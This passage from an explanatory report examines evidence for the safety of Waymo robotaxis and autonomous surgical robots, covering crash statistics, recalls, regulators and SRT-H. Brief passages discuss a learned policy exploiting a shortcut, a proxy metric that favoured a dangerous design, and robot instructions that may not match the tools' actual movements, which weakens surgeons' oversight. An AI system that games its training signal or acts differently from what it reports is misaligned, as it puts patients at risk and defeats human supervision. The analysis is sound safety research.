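The crash rate for human drivers comes from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.

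Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. This is the fair choice, even though it makes human drivers' record look worse because the average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either of them.

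### How far to trust the comparison

Several obvious problems with the comparison are too small to explain the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers. For example, the police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure to match. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

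The benchmark is also the average driver, a lower standard than Britain's careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate in the same way. If their rate were half the average, they would have had 29 serious crashes to Waymo's three, which would still be about 90% fewer for Waymo.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars have better safety equipment. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. Robotaxis also sometimes travel without passengers, which leaves fewer people inside to hurt. That can't explain much of the fall in crashes that set off an airbag, because airbags go off in an empty car too.

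Other gaps in the comparison are harder to dismiss. It does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it covers cities with little snow. It also pools every software version since driverless service began, so years of good driving could hide a new fault.

The total can also hide differences between types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the human figure, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it, at 88 against 169. Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 will include some in which inattentive drivers ran into the back of a robotaxi. They may also include some in which the robotaxi braked for no good reason, so this category is the place to start looking for harm caused by needless stopping.

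There is less independent confirmation than the volume of data suggests. Waymo's page quotes David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), as saying that the company's openness will support independent research and foster public trust. He is endorsing the publication of the data, not the result. Waymo's own researchers developed the benchmark, although they published it in peer-reviewed journals. The crash list and mileage are free to download, so sceptics can at least redo the calculation with different assumptions.

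It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that the $3/n$ bound would require without a death, but the software has changed too often for that bound to apply. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructing crashes that people caused doesn't test for mistakes that only a robot would make.

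### School buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a conflict between these two aims when it changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly classed themselves as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

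An update to one part of the system had made an old courtesy rule dangerous. Testing only the new predictions might have shown an improvement, so the team would also have needed to check every behaviour that relied on them.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a school bus's stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, but Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the Austin school district describing a car that passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road.

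The fix may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every car had the new software. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix failed. It will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

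St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but citations undercount violations because somebody has to see the car and report it. The first case that Waymo itself found did not lead to a citation.

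### Floods, dead traffic lights and hand signals

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo first responded that same day by narrowing the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

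This was a sensible stopgap because Waymo could do it within hours and without understanding the fault. But it relies on predicting where floods will occur, so a car could still encounter deep water from a burst water main on a dry day.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind.

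Suppose each of 1,000 self-driving cars asks remote staff for help once every five hours, and each answer takes a minute. Three or four people could handle the average load, so a staff of ten seems ample. But if a power cut makes every car ask within the same few minutes, those ten people will need 100 minutes to answer them all. A safety case that relies on remote help therefore has to consider events that affect the whole fleet at once, because the average rate of requests is a poor guide to the worst hour. The operator could add staff, or let cars proceed without confirmation at junctions they can already handle.

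Self-driving cars can also have trouble when police officers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The resulting recall concerned cars that stopped for a hand signal but did not stay stopped. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. The software in the Cruise crash also lost track of a person it still needed to take into account.

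### Closed freeway lanes and the November ban

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also enabled remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

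The same kind of failure returned in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway trips |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
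| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause on freeways elsewhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, for closed lanes and for hand signals |

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports the October and November incident counts from Waymo's recall filing. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports the 6 November software update from the same filing. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three-car incident to 5 November, but the filing dates it to 9 November. Rivers places the encounter with the police a day later.

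Each of the two recalls covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals by 6 November. It had no remedy for closed lanes when it filed, so it is keeping its cars off freeways for now.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but eleven events are too few to be reassuring. The 95% upper limit on the chance that such an event ends in a collision is 24%. The three cars on 9 November probably weren't independent, so the limit should be higher.

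It is also unclear whether the June software helped. There were thirteen cases in April and May and eleven in the autumn, but without the freeway mileage for each period, nobody outside Waymo can compare the rates. The failures continued, and three came only days after a further update.

### What the regulators can do

The two main regulators have different powers. NHTSA collects crash reports from every operator, investigates possible defects and receives the companies' recall reports. It can also press a company to do more than it first offers. After the flood recall, for example, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because the first one didn't describe a final remedy. A recall seldom takes robotaxis off the road, because Waymo owns the cars and can update their software remotely.

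California's DMV can act much faster because it controls the permit driverless cars need to operate in the state. It added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department did this because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

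That condition puts the burden of proof on the company, as a safety case does. In the school-bus query, by contrast, the cars keep running while NHTSA works out whether the remedy was adequate. Leaving them on the road in the meantime is easier to defend when a fault is rare and its consequences are mild than when a child could be crossing in front of the bus.

### Wrong goals or missing skills?

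Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill starts with checking what the robot detected. Waymo's filings allow a partial answer:

| Failure | Did the car detect the problem? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Yes, and it stopped or began to | Wrong priority, set off by a wrong prediction |
| Flooded road | Yes, and it slowed | Too weak a response, or poor judgement of the water |
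| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Apparently not | Missing skill in recognising the closure |
| Coned lanes in San Francisco, May | Unclear | Missing skill, wrong priority or both |
| Police holding back traffic | Unclear | Perhaps no grasp of what the police were doing |
| Hand signals | Yes, then it lost sight of the officer | Missing skill in allowing for someone out of view |
| Dead traffic lights | Yes | Mainly too few staff for the requests |

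The school-bus failure comes closest to a wrong goal. The car detected the bus and could have stayed still, but it drove on to get out of the way. Waymo's engineers had deliberately included the aim of not blocking buses, and nothing in the filing suggests that the car learned it by accident, so this doesn't appear to be goal misgeneralisation. The engineers had ranked this aim above waiting for the bus, which was a bad ranking for a case in which the predictions were wrong. The remedy changed the ranking so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority.

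A closed-track test could help show whether the incidents after the fix had the same cause or a new one. Waymo could stop a bus with its lights flashing, first with nothing behind the self-driving car and then with another bus waiting there. If the car moved only when it seemed to be blocking something, the ranking would still be at fault. If it moved equally often either way, the engineers should look at how well it recognises the lights and the stop arm.

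The filing attributes the construction-zone incidents to wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. These faults need different remedies, and the filing does not specify which one occurred on 18 May. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said his car "started freaking out" where the lanes merged, which is consistent with software that could not work out the layout but also with a car avoiding other traffic. Only the logs, which Waymo has, could settle the question. The public evidence therefore supports one fairly clear case of a wrong priority and none of a learned proxy goal.

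### Would better handling of the unforeseen have helped?

Designers could have foreseen most of these unusual situations, since driving manuals cover floods, roadworks and school buses. A monitor that detects unfamiliar input would probably have done little about the school buses, because the scene may have looked normal. It would have been redundant on the flooded road, where the car had already detected the danger. Preventing these failures required a better rule for what the car should do next.

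The stopping rule shows what was wrong with the old rule. Even a tiny chance that a child is crossing justifies staying stopped, because hitting the child could kill them and holding up a bus for half a minute does very little harm.

The police roadblock is a better example of a situation that calls for judgement. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the manoeuvre, which Californians call a traffic break. Patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane to stop anyone passing, usually so that workers can clear debris or a crash ahead. The robotaxi tried to pass them. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one, but he guessed that the police didn't want anyone to pass, so he slowed down and stayed behind.

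A car that could infer the purpose of such a manoeuvre would not need a rule for it. It might also cope better with unfamiliar patterns of cones, since a closure has the same purpose however somebody arranges them. Researchers working on generalising human intent are trying to produce this ability, though so far mostly in games and on tabletops. A cruder remedy, available now, is for the car to slow down, stay behind other traffic and ask for help when its software can't determine why police or cones are in its path. On a freeway it should not simply stop, because the car behind may be travelling at 65 mph.

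Hogan expects Waymo to solve these problems one at a time, recall by recall, much as people learn from experience. This is partly plausible, since a fix for one car's mistake can be sent to every car in the fleet. But the approach works only if the fixes hold in slightly different conditions, which the autumn's closed-lane incidents make doubtful, and if no one is killed the first time a mistake occurs.

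### Why a good average and a ban can both be right

The crash comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so its 95% figure doesn't directly support operating there. Someone can therefore accept every number in the record and still support the ban.

Even if the record included freeways, a serious problem in a rare situation might barely change the average. Suppose a car has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles in ordinary driving, about Waymo's published rate, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, but 21 per million miles in closed lanes, a hundred times the human average. If one mile in 10,000 is in a closed lane, the car's overall rate rises only to about 0.012, still 94% below the human rate. Road crews working in closed lanes would face an extreme hazard even though passengers would be far safer than in an ordinary car.

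The crew also bears that risk while getting little benefit from the service. The closure is supposed to protect them, and they can't choose which cars drive past. Waymo's safety case sets separate criteria for separate hazards, so a repeated failure of this kind would also be a reason to act under that safety case, however good the average.

Because of the ban, some people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway will drive themselves or take a taxi with a human driver, and others will spend longer on surface streets. If Waymo's cars are as safe on open freeways as they are in cities, this will cause some injuries that they would have avoided, though nobody can yet say how many. A complete ban would have done more harm, because it would also have removed the cars from the streets where their record is strongest. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California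 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, and it can continue to do so on other roads.

The case for lifting the restriction should rest on encounters with closures rather than on total miles. Three hundred varied encounters without an incursion would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the incursion rate at about 1% per encounter, if the software stayed the same and the closures resembled real ones. Waymo could stage many of these encounters on a closed track, using cones, flashing lights and patrol cars, and run the rest with a safety driver at the wheel, so road crews would not have to take part in the experiment.

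## Surgical robots: from surgeon control to supervised autonomy

Surgeons still control the robots used in hospitals, so autonomous surgery has no operating record comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo can also rehearse a situation such as a closed lane with cones on a track, whereas teams building autonomous surgical robots mostly rehearse on organs from dead animals, although *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a learned controller operating on live rabbits. A safety case for autonomous surgery therefore has to rely on small experiments and on the supervising surgeon.

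### Levels of autonomy

Researchers often grade surgical robots on a six-level scale modelled on the car industry's, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery*, a 2026 review, explains. In outline:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls everything |
| 1: assistance | Steadies a tool or keeps it out of a marked area | Moves the tool throughout |
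| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Starts each task and watches |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out once approved | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4: high autonomy | Decides on a series of steps and carries them out | Supervises and can step in |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. They include the da Vinci, which surgeons used for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025. A few robots are exceptions because they mill bone along a plan that the surgeon has approved. Bone is easier to plan for because it keeps its shape. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the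 newest da Vinci gained European clearance for force feedback in September. Force feedback gives the surgeon more information about the tissue, but the robot remains at level 0.

The scale describes who decides, but a safety case must also cover how much harm an error could cause. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) describes a system that moved the camera by itself through complete operations in live trials. A bad camera movement spoils the view, and the surgeon can stop cutting until the view returns. A robot that performs a single cut beside an artery may have less autonomy but needs a much stronger safety case.

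### The humanoid operations in San Diego

In July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from two live pigs. One robot led the first operation with a surgeon assisting, and two robots did the second together, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* reports that surgeons controlled every movement from a console beside the operating table. This makes the operations teleoperation (level 0), although the ABC headline suggests autonomy.

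The experiment tested whether a general-purpose humanoid, the Unitree G1, was precise enough for surgery. A safety case for the robot would need evidence about the accuracy of its hands, the delay between the surgeon's movements and its own, and what its arms do if the connection fails. It would need very little evidence about what goals the robot had learned, because the surgeon decides what it does.

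The separation is less clean when the surgeon is far away. One of the San Diego surgeons imagines such robots on ships or in villages, and Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, describes companies preparing for surgeons who are often hundreds of miles from the patient. If the link drops during an operation, there may be nobody at the bedside who can finish it. The robot then has to act without instructions, even if it only holds still, so long-distance teleoperation needs a small amount of autonomy as a fallback.

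### How SRT-H works

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) describes the best-known attempt at a more autonomous surgical robot. The system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, controls a research version of the da Vinci. It performs one phase of gallbladder removal, closing off and cutting the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery.

The phase has 17 tasks. First the robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left-hand tube, backing away after each one so that someone can reload the applier. Next it cuts between the second and third clips and backs away again. The work on the left-hand tube takes eight tasks, which the robot then repeats on the right-hand tube.

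Two learned controllers, which engineers call policies, divide the work:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. It produces a task instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me".
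3. If the flag is off, the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If the flag is on, it receives the corrective instruction instead.
4. The low-level policy combines that sentence with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

Both policies learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, about 18,300 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, lasting some 20 hours. In about 5,200 of these, the operator deliberately started with a tool in the wrong place and then showed how to recover. Skilled demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so without such examples a robot that learns by imitation has few chances to learn how to recover from them.

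A surgical resident trained two research assistants without clinical qualifications to record the demonstrations, and one of them recorded 94%. Relying so heavily on one person may be a weakness. The spleen robot's training recordings reflected how one surgeon approached the tissue, which is probably why it misjudged contact. To reuse each specimen, the assistants did most of the clipping with non-locking clips and stopped most cuts before the scissors closed.

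### What eight successes show

The team tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 tasks on every one without anyone steering it. It still paused for people to load the clips and swap the clip applier for scissors.

Press reports described this as 100% accuracy, but that figure measures how many procedures the robot finished, not how many mistakes it made. According to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, or roughly once every three tasks. A video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page shows a mistake and an impressive recovery. The clip applier goes for both tubes at once before a corrective instruction redirects it to one.

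*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the high-level policy was right 97% of the time about the next task, 95% about the correction flag and 70% about the corrective instruction. The robot chooses an instruction every three seconds, so in five minutes it would make 100 choices, and about three would name the wrong task. The next choice can correct most such errors, but not one that has already led to a cut.

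The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but its movements were shorter and smoother. For this comparison, the team modified the tools not to clip or cut so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. The robot's slower speed matters little during a calm planned operation but a great deal during a bleed.

Kim and colleagues also varied the robot's starting position and stained the tissue with red dye to imitate blood. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) says the robot coped with both. These are useful tests of distribution shift, since the training data contained no dyed tissue. But dye only changes the colour of the scene, while a real bleed keeps covering the tissue until someone stops it. Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins group, compared the system to a robot that can drive on "any road, in any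 condition", but tests on eight specimens can't support that comparison.

With so few trials, the $3/n$ rule is too rough, so it is better to use the exact equation behind it. The 95% upper limit $p$ on the failure rate after eight clean procedures satisfies $(1-p)^8 = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31.$$

A robot that failed in 3 out of 10 procedures would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row.

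Counting tasks instead of procedures doesn't improve this limit. Eight procedures contain 136 tasks, which would put the limit at about 2.2% per task if the tasks were independent. But a procedure needs 17 successes in a row, so the limit per procedure is still $1 - 0.978^{17}$, or about 31%. Long procedures are hard to automate for the same reason. A robot that succeeds at 99% of its tasks would still fail in about 16% of these procedures.

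Suppose surgeons cause a serious injury in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. Showing by this method alone that a robot is no worse would take about 1,000 procedures without a serious injury. Kim and colleagues call their work a milestone toward clinical deployment. Eight successes in eight procedures are strong evidence that the approach can work, but they provide almost no information about rare injuries.

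### What dead tissue cannot test

Organs on a bench leave out many of the things that make surgery unpredictable. The preparation that Hansen and colleagues describe for the training specimens removed several more:

| In a patient | On the bench |
|---|---|
| Cut vessels bleed and hide the tissue | Nothing bleeds |
| Breathing moves the organs | A third robotic arm holds the gallbladder still |
| Fat and inflamed tissue may cover both tubes | A person has already cleared the tissue around them |
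| An artery may cross the duct or branch | The team excluded such specimens, about 10% of the total |
| Bile leaks from a badly closed duct | A clamp keeps the bile in |
| The camera moves and its lens fogs | The camera stays where the team put it |
| Tools pass through narrow ports in the abdomen | An open frame stands in for the ports, and the wrist cameras would not fit through real ones |

These limits are reasonable for an early experiment, but they affect how to describe the robot's operating domain. Somebody has to recognise unusual anatomy before the robot starts, and clearing the tissue is itself one of the difficult parts of the operation. ZME Science puts SRT-H at level 4 on the autonomy scale, which seems generous for a robot that starts after a person has made the hardest judgement and then follows a fixed order of tasks.

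### From dead tissue to living animals

Robots had operated autonomously on live animals before SRT-H. In 2022 an earlier Johns Hopkins system, STAR, operated on a live pig, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a predetermined plan. Yee and colleagues also cite a system, trained in simulation, that did three assistive tasks in a live animal, including placing clips. In their own study, a learned controller cut living tissue with an electrosurgical tool, which they believe was a first.

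The team attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. A policy trained on these recordings then controlled two robotic arms in four other rabbits, all on one day. In three of them, it carried out the operation from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, the left arm began in an awkward position and a joint limit stopped it before the policy could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive and apparently healthy a week later.

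The policy needs the current phase of the operation as an input, and a separate program was meant to identify it from the video. On a rabbit cadaver, that program typically jumped to the final phase, cutting, within about 11 seconds. In the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon, besides watching, set the phase by pressing a key. Without that help, the robot might have tried to cut before it had lifted the appendix. This reliance on the surgeon puts the system closer to level 2 than level 4 on the scale.

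One completed failure-free run per animal gives very loose limits on the failure rate. With one failure in four animals, the 95% upper limit is about 75%. If the fourth rabbit is excluded because the policy never got control, the limit for three failure-free runs is still 63%.

The study is more informative about what counts as good evidence. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 runs each. Developers often judge such designs by how closely their movements match recordings of a surgeon that were not used in training. In one series of designs, this match steadily improved while the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point in the body rose from 6% to 69%. A safety case that used the match as evidence of safety would have favoured the most dangerous design in the series.

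Some of the designs that looked safe in the simulator did too little to complete an operation on a patient. One almost never strained the entry point, partly because it never closed its jaws on the tissue. The team therefore chose the design that most often reached and gripped the tissue without a violation.

Yee and colleagues also prevented the policy from learning one shortcut by withholding whether the jaws were open or closed. Otherwise, it learned to keep closing jaws that were already closed. The recordings alone would not have ruled this out, because jaws that are closing in one image are usually still closing in the next.

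No learned policy seems to have cut soft tissue in a person in a published trial. Surgeons who commented on SRT-H expected a careful pilot study to come first, and one who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee thought clinical use was years away.

### A safety case for clipping a duct

A safety case for a whole gallbladder removal would be enormous, so a team would do better to start with one step. Suppose the claim is that a robot can clip and cut the cystic duct safely enough under a surgeon's supervision. The figures and rules in this example are invented.

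The operating domain might include planned operations on adults in which the surgeon has cleared the tissue and confirmed that exactly two tubes lead to the gallbladder. It would exclude acute inflammation, active bleeding, a duct too wide for the clips, and an artery that branches or crosses the duct. The surgeon would have to sit at the console with both hands free. Only a person can check most of these conditions, so the safety case depends on the surgeon even before the robot moves.

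The worst error is to clip and cut the main bile duct, which drains the liver, after mistaking it for the cystic duct. The patient may then need major reconstructive surgery. Robots like SRT-H have a specific weakness here because their instructions refer to the "left tube" and the "right tube". Hansen and colleagues note that the left tube is "typically" the cystic duct. Since the team excluded specimens with crossing tubes, few or none of the demonstrations could teach the robot the difference between "clip the duct" and "clip the tube on the left", just as no CoinRun training level separated the coin from the right-hand wall.

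This is closer to a badly specified goal than to goal misgeneralisation, because people chose the wording. It would be fairly easy to test whether the robot follows the anatomy or the position by using the excluded specimens, which are useless for ordinary training.

The remaining hazards are easier to see once the success criteria are explicit. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical policies in a simulated world, counts a first clip as successful if the applier surrounds the correct tube and closes, and the clip stays on when the applier opens. That is a reasonable test of skill. A clip could meet it while closing only part of the duct, though, and bile would then leak into the abdomen. The safety case needs its own list:

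| Hazard | How the team could detect or prevent it |
|---|---|
| The robot clips the wrong tube | The surgeon marks the duct on the screen, and the applier can't close outside the mark |
| The clip catches both tubes | A separate detector checks that tissue is visible between the tubes before the applier closes |
| The clip closes only part of the duct | The robot shows a close view of the clip's tips, which should extend past the duct |
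| The robot cuts on the wrong side of a clip | The scissors stay locked until the surgeon approves their position |

The mark is the kind of simple limit that protects a patient regardless of what the robot has learned to aim at. It has to move with the tissue, so the team would also need to show that the mark stays on the duct as the patient breathes.

The last row requires approval because the surgeon could not otherwise intervene in time. Suppose the surgeon needs four seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and take the controls, but the scissors close in one second. Even a surgeon who was watching closely could not stop a wrong cut. Requiring approval prevents the robot from cutting until the surgeon responds. A misplaced clip is less urgent because a surgeon can often remove it. Waiting for approval before every clip might add delay for little benefit, and the surgeon might get into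 the habit of approving without looking.

If the robot has to stop, the right way to do it depends on how far it has got:

| Where the robot is | What happens if it simply stops or withdraws | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the duct | Very little | Stop and call the surgeon |
| Applier half closed on the duct | Withdrawing could tear the duct, and the loose clip could fall into the abdomen | Hold still until the surgeon closes or opens it |
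| Two clips on, nothing cut | Very little for some minutes | Stop and ask |
| Scissors partly through the duct | Bile leaks, and tension on the gallbladder could tear the rest | Relax the tension slightly and hand over |
| Artery cut, clip slipping | The patient bleeds | Keep pressure on the vessel while the surgeon takes over |

In the stopping rule, $S$ is close to zero for the first and third rows and may approach $H$ for the last. A robot with one fixed threshold for doubt would be too bold at some points and too cautious at others. It must also identify which row applies, and that judgement failed in the rabbit study.

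### What the FDA requires

A company that wanted to sell such a robot in the United States would need authorisation from the FDA. Makers of teleoperated surgical robots have mostly used the 510(k) route, which is for devices equivalent to one already on sale. It would be hard to argue that a robot that chooses where to put a clip is equivalent to one that copies a surgeon's hand movements. The other two main routes are De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, for devices with the highest risk. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and normally requires clinical trials.

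In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what applications for surgical robots should include. Its subjects include delay, control of the instruments, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026). Most of these concern whether the robot reliably does what the surgeon commands. An autonomous robot would also have to meet such criteria, but meeting them would not show that it makes good decisions.

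The draft is open to change. Industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and raised questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The questions about animal testing and simulation matter most for autonomy, since the rabbit study suggests that success on dead tissue may not carry over to living tissue. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI and surgical robots are both among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 financial year.

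Software updates need separate treatment because a learned controller may improve several times a year. The FDA lets a maker agree certain changes with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan, and it issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and how they could affect benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

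For the duct-clipping robot, a sensible plan might allow retraining the detector on more images, provided the retrained detector passes every case that an earlier version failed. The plan should not allow removing the surgeon's approval before a cut, because that change would invalidate much of the safety case, even though it could take only one line of code.

A plan of this kind assumes that the maker controls its own software. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If a device relies on another company's foundation model, that company may change the model without the device maker deciding to, a difficulty raised in the FDA paper (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA is considering a voluntary scheme under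 which model developers would give it confidential information. The device maker would still have to demonstrate safety, and could do so most easily by fixing the model version it uses.

On 2 and 3 December 2026 the FDA held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remotely operated capabilities. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the purpose as exchanging ideas that could help evaluate benefits and risks. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, so it has long experience of evaluating robots. It has much less experience with robots that make surgical decisions, and a workshop can't settle how much evidence those robots will need.

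### Injuries under surgeon control

Surgical robots have been linked to patient harm even with a surgeon at the controls. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about robotic surgery that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Some described burnt or broken instrument pieces falling into patients, and others described electrical sparks or tools that moved unintentionally. In about 7% of cases, the team switched to surgery without the robot.

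These historical figures can't provide a failure rate for today's robots. Many events go unreported, and a report that a patient died does not establish that the robot was responsible. The figures are still useful for building a hazard list, because an autonomous robot would use similar arms and instruments and could break in the same ways. They also show that mechanical failures happen even when a surgeon is in control, although someone who can finish the operation is then already involved.

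### Is a supervising surgeon a real safeguard?

Developers of autonomous surgical robots usually answer doubts about safety by saying that a surgeon can step in. The SRT-H paper argues that no learning robot is perfect, so people should be able to guide it easily, and surgeons can correct the SRT-H robot by speaking to it. The best support for this view comes from the rabbit study, in which the surgeon supplied the judgement that the software lacked and completed the one operation that the robot could not.

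Sceptics can reply that this surgeon was taking part, by pressing a key at every change of phase, but research on handover suggests that attention and skill both decline in someone who only watches a robot succeed hundreds of times. Surgeons also can't react in time to a cut that takes one second. Displaying the robot's instructions in plain words doesn't solve the problem either. SRT-H may display "place second clip on left tube" while its applier is closing on both tubes, because the high-level policy generates the displayed instruction but the low-level policy controls how the tools move.

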